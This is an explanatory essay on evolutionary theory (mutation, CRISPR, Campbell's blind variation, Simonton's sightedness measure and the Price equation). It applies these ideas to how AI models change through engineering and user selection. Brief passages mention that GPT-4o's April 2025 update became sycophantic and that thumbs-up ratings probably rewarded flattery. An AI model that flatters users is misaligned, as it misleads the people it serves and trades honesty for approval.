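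Researchers still disagree about what produces the late colonies. One explanation is that starvation raises the mutation rate. The other is that a few bacteria happen to carry extra copies of the faulty gene. Together, the copies let these bacteria grow slowly, and each extra copy adds another chance for a mutation to produce a working gene. The second explanation may also account for the valine result, because that test would have detected slow growth by the whole population but perhaps not by a small minority.

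In *The Origin of Mutants Under Selection* (2015), Maisnier-Patin and Roth favour selection and think the system may not need any rise in the mutation rate. Supporters of stress-induced mutation had already raised two objections to the extra-copies explanation in *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* (2010). First, some colonies had only repaired bacteria at the two-cell stage, which left no time for a slow-growing stage. Second, disabling the gene for one DNA-copying enzyme prevented the extra copies without reducing the number of repairs. In *Selective Inbreeding* (2019), Nguyen, Maisnier-Patin and colleagues proposed a new selection model in which genetic crosses between bacteria drive the process.

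This dispute has limited bearing on the meaning of "random". As *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (2018) points out, both main explanations have mutations occurring independently of their effect on fitness. Neither requires a bacterium to identify a useful mutation before making it.

### Inherited immunity and protected genes

Bacteria can also acquire resistance to viruses in a way that looks much more like the hypothesis Luria and Delbrück rejected. Many species have a defence system called CRISPR. When a virus attacks, the bacterium may cut out a piece of the virus's DNA and insert it into its own. It then makes RNA copies of the piece, and if the virus returns, these guide enzymes to destroy the matching DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the piece and the protection it provides.

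Koonin and Wolf regard this as true inheritance of an acquired trait, an idea usually associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Wideman, Inkpen and colleagues reject this label in *Mutationism, not Lamarckism, captures the novelty of CRISPR–Cas*. They place mutation mechanisms on a continuum from random copying errors to highly directed changes, with more directed changes generally more likely to be beneficial. The continuum is more helpful than the label because CRISPR is not perfectly directed. A bacterium can insert a piece of its own DNA by mistake and then attack itself.

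Selection still acts on bacteria with CRISPR. Those that have stored a useful piece of viral DNA survive the next attack more often than those that haven't, and their descendants inherit that piece, so Lewontin's conditions hold. But selection explains less here than in Luria and Delbrück's 1943 cultures, where resistance matched the virus because the virus had killed every bacterium without it. With CRISPR, the match exists as soon as the bacterium copies the virus's DNA, before any differences in survival. Selection explains how the immunity becomes common but not why it fits that particular virus. It presumably also explains why bacteria have CRISPR, since the ability to store viral DNA must itself have evolved.

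Evidence from thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, is more disputed. In 2022, Monroe and colleagues reported that new mutations were about half as frequent inside the plant's genes as elsewhere, and rarer still in genes essential to its survival. They suggested that selection had shaped the mutation rate in a way that protects important genes. Critics replied in 2023 that errors in identifying mutations could have produced the pattern, and Monroe and colleagues defended their finding.

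If Monroe and colleagues are right that essential genes in plants mutate less often, a smaller share of mutations would be harmful, but a useful mutation would be no more likely in the conditions where the plant needs it. *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* (2023) notes that biologists have often treated "accidental" and "not Lamarckian" as the same thing when defining random mutation. A bias left by past selection would not be accidental, but it would not be Lamarckian either, because it would not respond to present need.

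### When does selection deserve the credit?

If selection can act on directed variation, how much of the result does it explain? The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's influential answer, in *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), was that selection is the creative force in evolution only if variation is copious, small in its steps and undirected. If variants are scarce, what evolves depends mainly on which ones happen to arise. If a single mutation can produce a new organ, selection only preserves what the mutation created. And if variation tends towards what organisms need, a population would improve even without selection.

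The philosopher John Beatty has traced the history of this claim, including a long argument with the mutationists, early geneticists who gave mutation a much larger role. They held that a new form arises by mutation and spreads because it happens to be useful. In *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"* (2017), Stoltzfus quotes Simpson's complaint that the mutationists had solved the problem of adaptation "by abolishing it". Simpson wanted an account in which selection builds adaptations, but in the mutationists' account it only determines whether they are kept or eliminated.

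Gould's third requirement needs some qualification, because variation can influence the result without being biased towards anything useful. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (2023) describes an experiment in which Couce and colleagues exposed 192 lines of *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines came from strains especially prone to particular kinds of mutation. The mutations that made the lines resistant differed according to the strain's bias, so the bias helped determine which kind of resistance evolved under selection by the drug.

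Two invented cases make Gould's point easier to apply to engineering. Suppose a company wants a model that can do a certain task, and that any version of the model either can do it or can't. In the first case, a program makes 1,000 versions by changing the model at random, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. In the second, an engineer who understands the task writes two versions, each with a 90% chance of working. In both cases the company tests every version and keeps one that works, if there is one. If $q$ is each version's chance of working and the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions works is

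$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| | Random changes | Engineered changes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions made | 1,000 | 2 |
| Chance of success if the company keeps one without testing | 0.1% | 90% |
| Chance of success if it tests them all | 63% | 99% |

The company selects in both cases, but testing accounts for nearly all of the success in the first and only nine percentage points in the second. The number of rejected versions does not reliably indicate how much testing contributes. If the engineer wrote 1,000 versions as good as her first two, the company would reject 999 of them but raise its chance of success only from 90% to almost 100%.

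The second case assumes a skilled engineer. If each of her versions had only a 5% chance of working, testing both would nearly double the chance of success, to just under 10%. Testing both would help less if the versions were not independent, because two versions based on the same mistaken idea will probably fail together. The engineer's knowledge may also have come from earlier trial and error, in which case selection would help explain her 90% chance of success, just as it may help explain CRISPR. But that would be selection among earlier attempts, not the company's choice between two versions.

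Even the first case falls short of what Gould meant by creative selection, because the company selects only once. Suppose instead that the task requires three changes, each of which turns up in one in 1,000 random versions. Finding all three at once would take about a billion versions on average. If each change improves the model a little by itself, the company can keep the first, make new versions from that model until it finds the second, and then do the same for the third. This takes about 3,000 versions on average. Selection has made a very unlikely combination easy to find, which is much the same reason Godfrey-Smith thinks it can help to explain the origin of eyes. The method fails if the first two changes are useless without the third, whereas an engineer who understood all three could make them together.

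Variation can also be directed towards one trait but not another. The engineers' foresight may explain much of whatever improved in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it cannot explain the sycophancy in the same way, because none of them was aiming for it. Engineers can therefore deserve most of the credit for a model's usefulness while selection by users explains more of its sycophancy.

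## Do engineers search blindly?

An engineer deserves credit for a successful change to the extent that she could foresee its success. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people owe all such foresight to earlier trial and error. His thesis, blind variation and selective retention (BVSR), is that all gains in knowledge rest on trying things without knowing which will succeed and keeping those that do. If he was right, an engineer's skill is itself partly a product of selection. His critics think he could defend the thesis only by calling people blind even when they can predict fairly well what will work.

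### What Campbell meant by "blind"

Campbell published the thesis in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) and developed it in *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974). His last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), reprints the core of the argument, which requires a source of variation, a consistent process that selects among the variants, and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected ones. In one of his examples, the immune system responds to a toxin by making many different antibodies and then mass-producing the ones that happen to disable it.

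He argues that if someone already knows which of several trials will succeed, running the trial teaches her nothing. Any gain in knowledge must therefore come from a trial whose result she could not foresee, so the trial that succeeds is as blind as those that fail. The argument is convincing when a person knows either everything or nothing about the result, but engineers usually have partial knowledge.

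Blind trials need not be random. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, quotes two of Campbell's 1960 conditions for blindness. Trials must be independent of the circumstances in which they occur, and a correct trial must be no more likely than an incorrect one, and no more likely at one point in a series than at another. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern is not random, but Campbell counted it as blind because it points in every direction in turn, whether or not a plane is there.

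An engineer does not seem to meet these conditions, since the problem she is working on affects what she tries. Campbell knew this, and most of his theory is about how people come to do better than the radar.

### Stand-ins for the world

An animal that can see a cliff can avoid it without falling off first. Campbell called sight a vicarious selector, meaning a stand-in for selection by the environment, because it lets the animal reject bad options before trying them. Pain and pleasure are stand-ins too, because an animal that repeats what feels good will mostly do what natural selection would have favoured. In people, thought can play the same role. Simonton writes that thinking ahead "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper by way of Daniel Dennett. Callebaut and Riedl, who wrote the preface to Campbell's last paper, suggest that the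 idea of stand-ins arranged in levels may be his most important contribution.

Campbell claimed that these shortcuts were themselves discovered through blind variation and selection, and that using them still involves the same process at some level. For example, an engineer can test ten wing shapes in a wind tunnel and build only the best, so no pilot has to fly the other nine. But she still has to try all ten shapes, and earlier engineers had to find out which tunnel results hold for real aircraft.

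On this view, foresight is the stored result of past trials. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* applies the idea to everyday problems. People rarely try things at random, because they expect certain things to work, but those expectations come from earlier successes and failures. The page also postulates that every case of "non-blindness" must have an explanation of this kind. This assumption covers the history of all knowledge, and nobody could check more than a small part of that history.

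Campbell applied the theory to directed search when he discussed the Logic Theorist, an early AI program that Herbert Simon helped to write in the 1950s. The program searched for proofs in logic, and one of its rules was to keep any step that made a statement more like the one it had to prove. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post, quotes Campbell's comment that such selectivity represents "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort" and so does not explain an innovative solution.

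Bruce Neilson thinks Campbell would call a search blind whenever its rules might be wrong. The post's author replies that using rules to narrow the search isn't blind, and that only the search through the remaining options is. The author's reading fits Campbell's words better, since Campbell goes on to contrast applying what one already knows with blindly generating alternatives. It also makes the thesis more useful. Engineers are rarely certain, so Neilson's reading would make nearly all engineering blind. On the author's reading, an engineer who narrows a thousand options to two has used foresight to reject 998, and only her search among the last two is blind.

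Stand-ins can also be bad. *The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that Campbell never properly explained what makes one thing a stand-in for another. He did recognise that stand-ins are imperfect, and in his last paper he compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street, whose appearance depends partly on the street and partly on the size and colour of the stones. Similarly, a model's test score depends partly on the model and partly on the test. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a stand-in for good answers, but the ratings probably also favoured flattery.

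### Simonton's measure of sightedness

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who defends BVSR, thinks the debate has lasted so long because neither side defined its terms. He proposes a measure of how "sighted" a set of ideas is, with blindness as its opposite. Each idea $i$ in a set of $k$ ideas gets three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $p_i$, is the initial probability that the person will come up with the idea. The second, $u_i$, is its usefulness, which in simple cases is 1 if the idea works and 0 if it doesn't. The third, $v_i$, is how much the person knows about its usefulness before trying it. The sightedness of the set is the average of their products:

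$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\,u_i\,v_i$$

Blindness is $1 - S$. Suppose an engineer might propose any of three changes to a model. Only change A would work, and the engineer has a moderate idea of how each would turn out.

| Change | Probability of proposing it ($p$) | Usefulness ($u$) | Prior knowledge ($v$) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
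| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.2, so $S$ is about 0.07 and blindness about 0.93. If she knew nothing in advance, $S$ would be zero, even though she would still be more likely to propose A than either of the others. If she knew for certain that A would work, she would propose only A, so the set would contain one idea and $S$ would be 1.

The third number distinguishes knowledge from luck. Simonton imagines a woman who habitually calls heads, without knowing that the coin is loaded towards heads. She is usually right, but it would be odd to call her sighted. Her guesses are not directed variation either, because the coin's bias is not why she calls heads.

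The formula's scores are hard to compare across sets of different sizes. Since the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, a set of three ideas can never score above one third, however much the person knows. Knowing that B would fail also adds nothing directly to the score, because B's usefulness is zero. Simonton expects people to leave out ideas they know to be useless, so this knowledge should show up in the probabilities, but much of engineering expertise is knowing what won't work. The measure is most useful as a reminder to ask what people knew before the test.

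### Do people's aims make a difference?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (1980) that scientists, unlike genes, have aims. Stein and Lipton (1989) quote his remark that "theories have people trying to make them better" in *Where Guesses Come From*. They answer that wanting to solve a problem matters only if it changes which guesses people make. If it does, it works as a heuristic, their word for anything that restricts guessing, and BVSR already has an explanation of heuristics. They move too quickly from aims to knowledge. An engineer does not learn by trial and error that she wants a faster aircraft. She may well have learned that way what makes aircraft fast, though, and this knowledge is what improves her guesses.

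Stein and Lipton accept that heuristics guide people's guesses. An astronomer's new hypothesis is nearly always about astronomy, and a chemist puzzled by one compound starts with what she knows about similar ones. Stein and Lipton compare heuristics to structures that evolved before their present use. Half a wing is no good for flying, but it may have helped an animal trap insects, and it made a whole wing possible. Similarly, a solution to an old problem can become the model for solving a new one. A heuristic may rest on an earlier heuristic, but they think the chain must end in a blind guess or in something innate.

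Stein and Lipton refuse to count innate heuristics in favour of their theory. Some defenders of BVSR had argued that even innate rules come from blind variation, because the brain evolved. Stein and Lipton point out that BVSR would then be true even of creatures who were born with all their beliefs and never made a guess, and would amount only to the claim that brains evolved. They argue instead that most heuristics in science are learned, since many apply to one field and change much faster than genes do.

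Today's guesses need not be blind, even if every learned heuristic begins with a blind guess. A new heuristic can come from reasoning about several old ones, and a modern aircraft designer can be right most of the time.

Stein and Lipton make a better point about failures that nobody sees. In an example they borrow from Dennett, a con man tells half of a list of gamblers that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. He then writes again only to those who got the correct prediction. After several rounds, the few people left think he can see the future. For a similar reason, scientists may seem to search less blindly than they do, if they forget their bad ideas or never become conscious of them. A company that publishes only the changes that worked may give the same impression.

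### Can blindness come in degrees?

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner distinguishes three meanings of "blind" in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (2009). Variation is random if every variant is equally likely, undirected if a variant's usefulness does not make it more likely to arise, and unjustified if nobody has yet shown that the variant is correct. Campbell's argument that a new discovery must go beyond existing knowledge shows at most that the discovery begins as an unjustified guess. An engineer's confident guess about an untested change is unjustified in this sense, but it may be strongly directed.

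Kronfeldner concludes that creative people do not search blindly, and that attempts to reconcile guided guessing with a Darwinian account fail. She also holds that variation can be more or less directed, but that undirected variation has no direction at all. Simonton replies that literal blindness has degrees, since a legally blind person can still see something. He adds that blind variation and selective retention (BVSR) does not depend on an analogy with Darwin. The philosopher Alexander Bain had published a version of it four years before *The Origin of Species*.

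It is sensible to describe engineers' searches as more or less blind, but accepting degrees of blindness weakens Campbell's original claim that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to all genuine increases in knowledge. If most searches are partly sighted, trials account for part of the increase and prior knowledge accounts for the rest. Kronfeldner could accept that too, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call a partly blind search "blind".

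### Is the thesis true by definition?

If any search that finds something new counts as blind, no discovery could be evidence against BVSR. Gary Cziko, who supports the thesis, admits in *Universal Selection Theory* that some ways of stating it make it true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried." He replies that this does not make the thesis false, and that it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute.

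Simonton faces the same charge because of how he defines creativity. He scores an idea as

$$c_i = (1-p_i)\,u_i\,(1-v_i)$$

so a creative idea is one that the person was unlikely to have, that works, and whose success is a surprise. His example is a puzzle in which people had to tie together two strings that hung too far apart to reach at once. Some used an extension cord, which was an obvious solution. Few thought of tying pliers to one string to make it swing like a pendulum. The pendulum was no more useful than the cord, but it was less probable and less obvious, so it gets a higher score.

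The formulas guarantee that a highly sighted idea is uncreative, because higher values of $p_i$ and $v_i$ raise sightedness and lower creativity. Simonton denies that this makes the theory empty. He says it predicts a triangular pattern, in which highly sighted ideas are never very creative, while blind ones range from useless to brilliant. That pattern is informative, but it also follows from the two formulas, so it would hold whatever engineers actually did.

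Researchers can test how blindly a particular group of people searches by asking them to predict the results of several trials, running the trials, and counting how often they were right. Most historical evidence about technology does not include such predictions, so it can support only looser conclusions.

### Wings, violins and wheels

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, used Campbell's theory to interpret the history of aircraft in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). One of his cases is the Davis wing, which the American company Consolidated used on its B-24 bomber. Its inventor, David Davis, derived its shape by reasoning that had no sound basis in aerodynamics. The wing did so well in wind-tunnel tests in 1937 that the engineers at first doubted their measurements. Consolidated adopted it because of the tests, without knowing why it worked.

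In another of Vincenti's cases, William Durand and Everett Lesley spent about ten years testing model propellers at Stanford University, varying the dimensions systematically and recording the results. Their trials were far from random, but they ran them because they could not yet calculate a propeller's performance from theory accurately enough for designers. Designers who later used the published data could choose a propeller with much more foresight, as Campbell's account of stored trials would lead us to expect.

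Vincenti's later paper, *The Retractable Airplane Landing Gear and the Northrop "Anomaly"* (1994), describes how aircraft designers in the early 1930s disagreed about landing gear. Some made wheels that folded away, which reduced drag but added weight and complexity, while Jack Northrop kept his fixed and enclosed them in streamlined covers. Vincenti argued that designers could not have known at the time which solution would win, though the choice looks obvious in hindsight. The case is good evidence that competent engineers can disagree about a major choice, but weaker evidence of how often they do, since historians tend to write about surprises and disputes.

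Violins may have improved with even less planning. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin and its ancestors* (2015), Nia, Jain, Liu and colleagues traced how the sound holes in violins and related instruments gradually changed from circles to long, thin f-shapes over several centuries. They calculated that air moves mainly near the edge of a hole, so a long, thin hole wastes less of its area. The change of shape made the instruments roughly twice as efficient at radiating power at their air resonance, an important low note of the body. The f-holes then grew about 30% longer over two centuries in the workshops of Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri, which raised the power by about 60%.

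Nia and colleagues compared the speed of these changes with the small errors makers would have introduced when copying an instrument by hand. The changes were slow enough for accidental errors to have supplied the variation, if makers or buyers then favoured the more powerful violins, so nobody needed to plan the f-hole. But a maker who deliberately lengthened the holes a little at a time could have left the same record, so we cannot tell from the measurements what Stradivari intended.

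Researchers can ask people in an experiment what they understand, as Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and colleagues did in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They gave people a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel gains speed more easily when its weights are close to the centre, and it gets a better start when they are arranged so that its centre of mass is off the axle. The best wheel is a compromise between these two effects.

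Derex and colleagues arranged people in 14 chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the last two wheels made by the person before, along with their speeds. The researchers tested people's understanding by asking which of two wheels would be faster. The wheels got faster along the chains, but understanding did not improve. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but this did not noticeably speed up progress. Most theories dealt with only one of the two factors. People who received such a theory tried a narrower range of wheels and understood the other factor less well.

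Osiurak, Lasserre, Arbanti and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment and found that people's understanding did increase as the wheel improved. Together, the two results suggest that how much people learn depends on details of the task and on how researchers measure understanding. Neither result shows that participants guessed at random, since a person may make sensible adjustments but be unable to predict which of two unfamiliar wheels is faster. But Derex and colleagues show that a technology can improve even when its makers understand it poorly, provided they can tell which version is better and copy it.

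### How far ahead can AI developers see?

AI research has a case similar to the Davis wing. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tested several "gated" replacements for a standard calculation in the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Each replacement multiplies two transformed versions of the input. The gated versions predicted missing text better. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". One of his variants, SwiGLU, later became standard in many models, including Meta's Llama.

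Shazeer's joke makes his search sound blinder than it was. Other researchers had already used gates successfully in a different kind of network, so he had reason to try them. But such reasons were not very reliable at the time. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer under the same conditions. The people who proposed the changes had presumably expected them all to help, but most did not improve the Transformer meaningfully. Shazeer's gates were among those that did.

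Developers can foresee the effect of making a model larger much better. They measure a model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the results. For a model with $N$ adjustable numbers, or parameters, trained on $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the predicted loss is

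$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.99. A model a quarter of the size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, needs a similar amount of computing but has a lower predicted loss, about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Besiroglu and colleagues showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published constants fit the data poorly, but the smaller model still has the lower predicted loss under their corrected constants. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

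These forecasts illustrate Campbell's theory well. Hoffmann and colleagues found the constants by training hundreds of models, not by deriving them from first principles, and the formula now lets developers reject a bad plan for a large model without carrying it out. Someone who looked only at Chinchilla would see a great deal of foresight in its design but miss the trials behind it, which involved 400 earlier models. Those models mainly supplied measurements, as Durand and Lesley's propellers had, rather than competing for survival as rival designs.

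The effects of choices about training data are harder to predict. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai, Bogin and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on 25 collections of text to test whether small models could show which collection would be best for a larger one. When they compared two collections using models with 150 million parameters, the better one was also better for models with a billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers who use a small model as a stand-in for a larger one are still selecting among data sets they have tried, but using less computation.

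Reinforcement learning has become more predictable in at least some settings. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor hours to compare training methods. Performance rose along an S-shaped curve, and for stable methods they could estimate the rest of the curve from its early part, as they did for a run of 100,000 processor hours. Such a forecast applies to a method that developers have already started running, so they can't use it to decide which new method to invent.

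Wen, Si, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of researchers' foresight in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked human experts and a language model which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The model, which was trained on about 6,000 earlier comparisons and could look up related papers, was right 64.4% of the time. In Simonton's terms, the experts had almost no prior knowledge of which ideas would do better, and the model had gained a little from past trials.

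The result probably overstates how blindly researchers search in their own work. Every idea in the test had been good enough for somebody to try and write up, so the test didn't measure how well experts reject hopeless ones. The experts were also judging other people's projects, with less information than a team has about its own. Still, choosing between two plausible ideas is a large part of research, and if experts can't do it reliably without an experiment, much of that choice depends on the experiment's result.

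A developer may know a model's loss months in advance and still be unsure what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined earlier results on whether performance at particular tasks improves predictably as loss falls, and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Loss is even less useful for predicting how a model will behave towards its users. It measures how well the model predicts text, so a company could forecast it perfectly and have no idea whether the finished assistant would flatter people.

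## How can the shares of design and selection be measured?

Developers foresee some effects of their changes better than others, so the balance between design and selection differs from trait to trait. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that George Price published in 1970, can help measure that balance for a single trait. It splits the change in the trait's average across a population into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and successors. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the equation applies to any two collections of things, living or not, as long as each member of the later collection descends from a member of the earlier one.

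### The Price equation, step by step

In a population of AI models, model $i$ has a trait with the value $z_i$, such as its score on a test of agreeableness, and leaves $w_i$ successors. The average value of the trait among those successors is $z_i + \Delta z_i$, so $\Delta z_i$ is the average change from parent to successor. $E$ and a bar over a letter both mean the average over all the parent models.

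A parent with two successors counts twice in the next generation, and a parent with none doesn't count at all. The new average is therefore

$$\bar z' = \frac{E[w(z+\Delta z)]}{\bar w}$$

Subtracting the old average, $\bar z$, gives the change:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{E(wz)-\bar w\,\bar z}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The top of the first fraction is the definition of a covariance, which is positive if models with high scores tend to leave more successors and negative if they tend to leave fewer. So the Price equation is

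$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Gardner calls the two parts the selection term and the transmission term. Animal breeders use the breeder's equation, which is closely related to the selection term, to predict the results of their choices.

Suppose four models differ in agreeableness and customers prefer the more agreeable ones. The developers think the models agree too readily, so they retrain every successor to score 0.10 lower on agreeableness than its parent.

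| Model's score | Number of successors | Score of each successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | none |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 |

The four models average 0.50. If we count each one as many times as it has successors, the average is 0.65, so the selection term is +0.15. The transmission term is −0.10, because every successor scores 0.10 less than its parent. The average therefore rises by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.55. The developers made each successor less agreeable than its parent, but someone who saw only the averages might think they had made their models slightly more agreeable.

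Now suppose that each model has exactly one successor and that engineers make each successor score 0.30 higher than its predecessor. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The selection term is zero because every model has the same number of successors, so the transmission term accounts for the whole increase.

Expressing the two terms as percentages makes sense only when they have the same sign. In the case where customers and developers pulled in opposite directions, selection would account for 300% of the change and retraining for −200%. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, compares opposed terms by dividing the size of one by the size of the other and taking the logarithm. Here the ratio before taking the logarithm is 1.5, which means that selection was 50% stronger than the retraining.

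### Guided variation

The retraining is an example of guided variation, in which people change what they inherit before passing it on. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used the term in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). A cook who improves her mother's recipe before teaching it to her son is guiding variation, and so is an engineer who changes a model before releasing the next version. In the Price equation, the effect of such changes belongs in the transmission term.

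Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that the transmission term matters much more in culture than in genetics. Cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random, so in genetics the term is usually close to zero. If an animal's body becomes steadily more streamlined, selection is almost the only plausible explanation. But people forget, simplify and improve what they learn, often in the same direction, so a steady trend in culture may owe little to selection.

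Nettle illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which every singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. The trait is how unpredictable a song is. Predictable songs are easier to remember and sing, so a population that moves towards them seems to be acquiring well-designed songs. Nettle ran the simulation under different assumptions:

- Learners prefer teachers with simple songs and on average copy them accurately. Selection makes the songs simpler.
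- Learners choose teachers at random but simplify what they hear. The songs become simpler without any selection.
- Learners prefer teachers with complicated songs, which carry prestige, but forget many of the details. The songs become simpler although selection favours complicated ones.

The graphs of average unpredictability look almost identical in all these cases, so they don't show what caused the change. A chart of AI models becoming more agreeable every year wouldn't show the cause either.

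Experiments can separate selection from biased copying by removing one of them. In one that Nettle describes, the public chose among tunes a computer had generated, which allowed selection but no biased copying. In another, people passed rhythms along a chain, so each person had exactly one successor and selection was impossible. Both experiments produced features common in human music. Other chain experiments, also without selection, have produced regular grammar and other features of language. Nettle concludes that transmission may explain more of the apparent design in culture than selection does, and he would reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases in which selection is prominent in producing design. If we follow him, the engineers who added 0.30 to every model were not taking part in a Darwinian process.

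Baravalle and Luque are more optimistic about Darwinian theories of culture. In *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, they argue that the Price equation is a suitable formal basis for a version of Boyd and Richerson's approach. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, is more doubtful about highly formal accounts because cultural reproduction does not fit them easily, and he stresses human agency. They disagree partly about whether a theory is still usefully Darwinian if transmission accounts for much of the change. The equation can't settle that question, but both sides can use it to agree on how much selection and transmission each contributed.

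### Why the transmission term is not simply "design"

The transmission term includes unintended changes, such as the simplification of songs by Nettle's forgetful singers. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this term covers everything the selection term leaves out, including lightning strikes. For an AI model, it includes the changes engineers intended, side effects they did not foresee, and chance differences between training runs.

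Separating intended from unintended change requires a record of what the developers were trying to do. Suppose the developers who made every successor 0.10 less agreeable had been aiming for a reduction of 0.20. We could then divide the transmission term into an intended change of −0.20 and an unintended one of +0.10. If the developers wrote down their aims and predictions before training, nobody would have to rely on their memory afterwards.

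Customers can also affect the transmission term. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer than GPT-5 in response to customer feedback. If we treat GPT-5 as the parent of GPT-5.1, the equation would assign the added warmth to transmission because it is a change from parent to successor.

The selection term also includes planned selection. A company that deliberately keeps its most agreeable model and drops the others is practising methodical selection, and the effect is in the selection term. The equation separates change caused by differences in the number of successors from change made between parent and successor. That is close to the distinction between selection and design, but not the same as the distinction between accidental and intended change.

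### The answer depends on what counts as a unit

When engineers added 0.30 to every model, the selection term was zero because the calculation compared only released models. But the lab may have found its improvement by trial and error. Suppose it retrained each model in three ways, which raised the score by 0, 0.10 and 0.30, and released only the best version. The average gain was about 0.13, which is what the lab could have expected from releasing a version at random. Selection inside the lab added the other 0.17.

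Frank (2011) explains this in general terms. Selection among the parts of a unit looks like biased transmission to someone who counts only whole units. In some yeasts, for example, shortened copies of the DNA in mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, multiply faster than full-length copies. This is selection within the cell, but someone who compares only whole cells will see daughter cells that differ from their mothers in a consistent direction.

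The split also changes if we count larger units. In the example where customers preferred agreeable models, suppose one company made the models that scored 0.2 and 0.4, and another made those that scored 0.6 and 0.8. The first company's models average 0.3 and have one successor between them, while the second's average 0.7 and have three. Selection between companies contributes +0.10. Selection within each company, where the more agreeable model left more successors, contributes another +0.05, but someone who compares companies will count that +0.05 as transmission.

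| Units compared | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Companies | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Both rows describe the same events correctly. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes whole trained models and their lineages as the units, and treats the training of a single model as "developmental optimisation", more like an organism's growth than its evolution. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the Price equation to learning algorithms. The algebra works with either choice, so the units should depend on the question. We should compare released models to find out how much customers' choices changed the models on sale, but we need the lab's discarded attempts to find out how well engineers could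 foresee what would work.

### Nearly two million models

To apply the equation to real models, we need a record of which models descend from which. The best public source is Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish models for others to download and adapt. Many users fine-tune an existing model, and the site lets them name it as the parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these entries to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models.

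The trees show that models differ greatly in how many descendants they have. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 children, but only two had children of their own. One of those had many more than the other, and the family reached 147 models over five generations. Which model counts as most successful also depends on the measure. The model with the most children on the site was FLUX.1-dev, which makes images, while the most downloaded model detects explicit pictures. Anyone applying the Price equation would have to decide whether $w$ stands for children or downloads.

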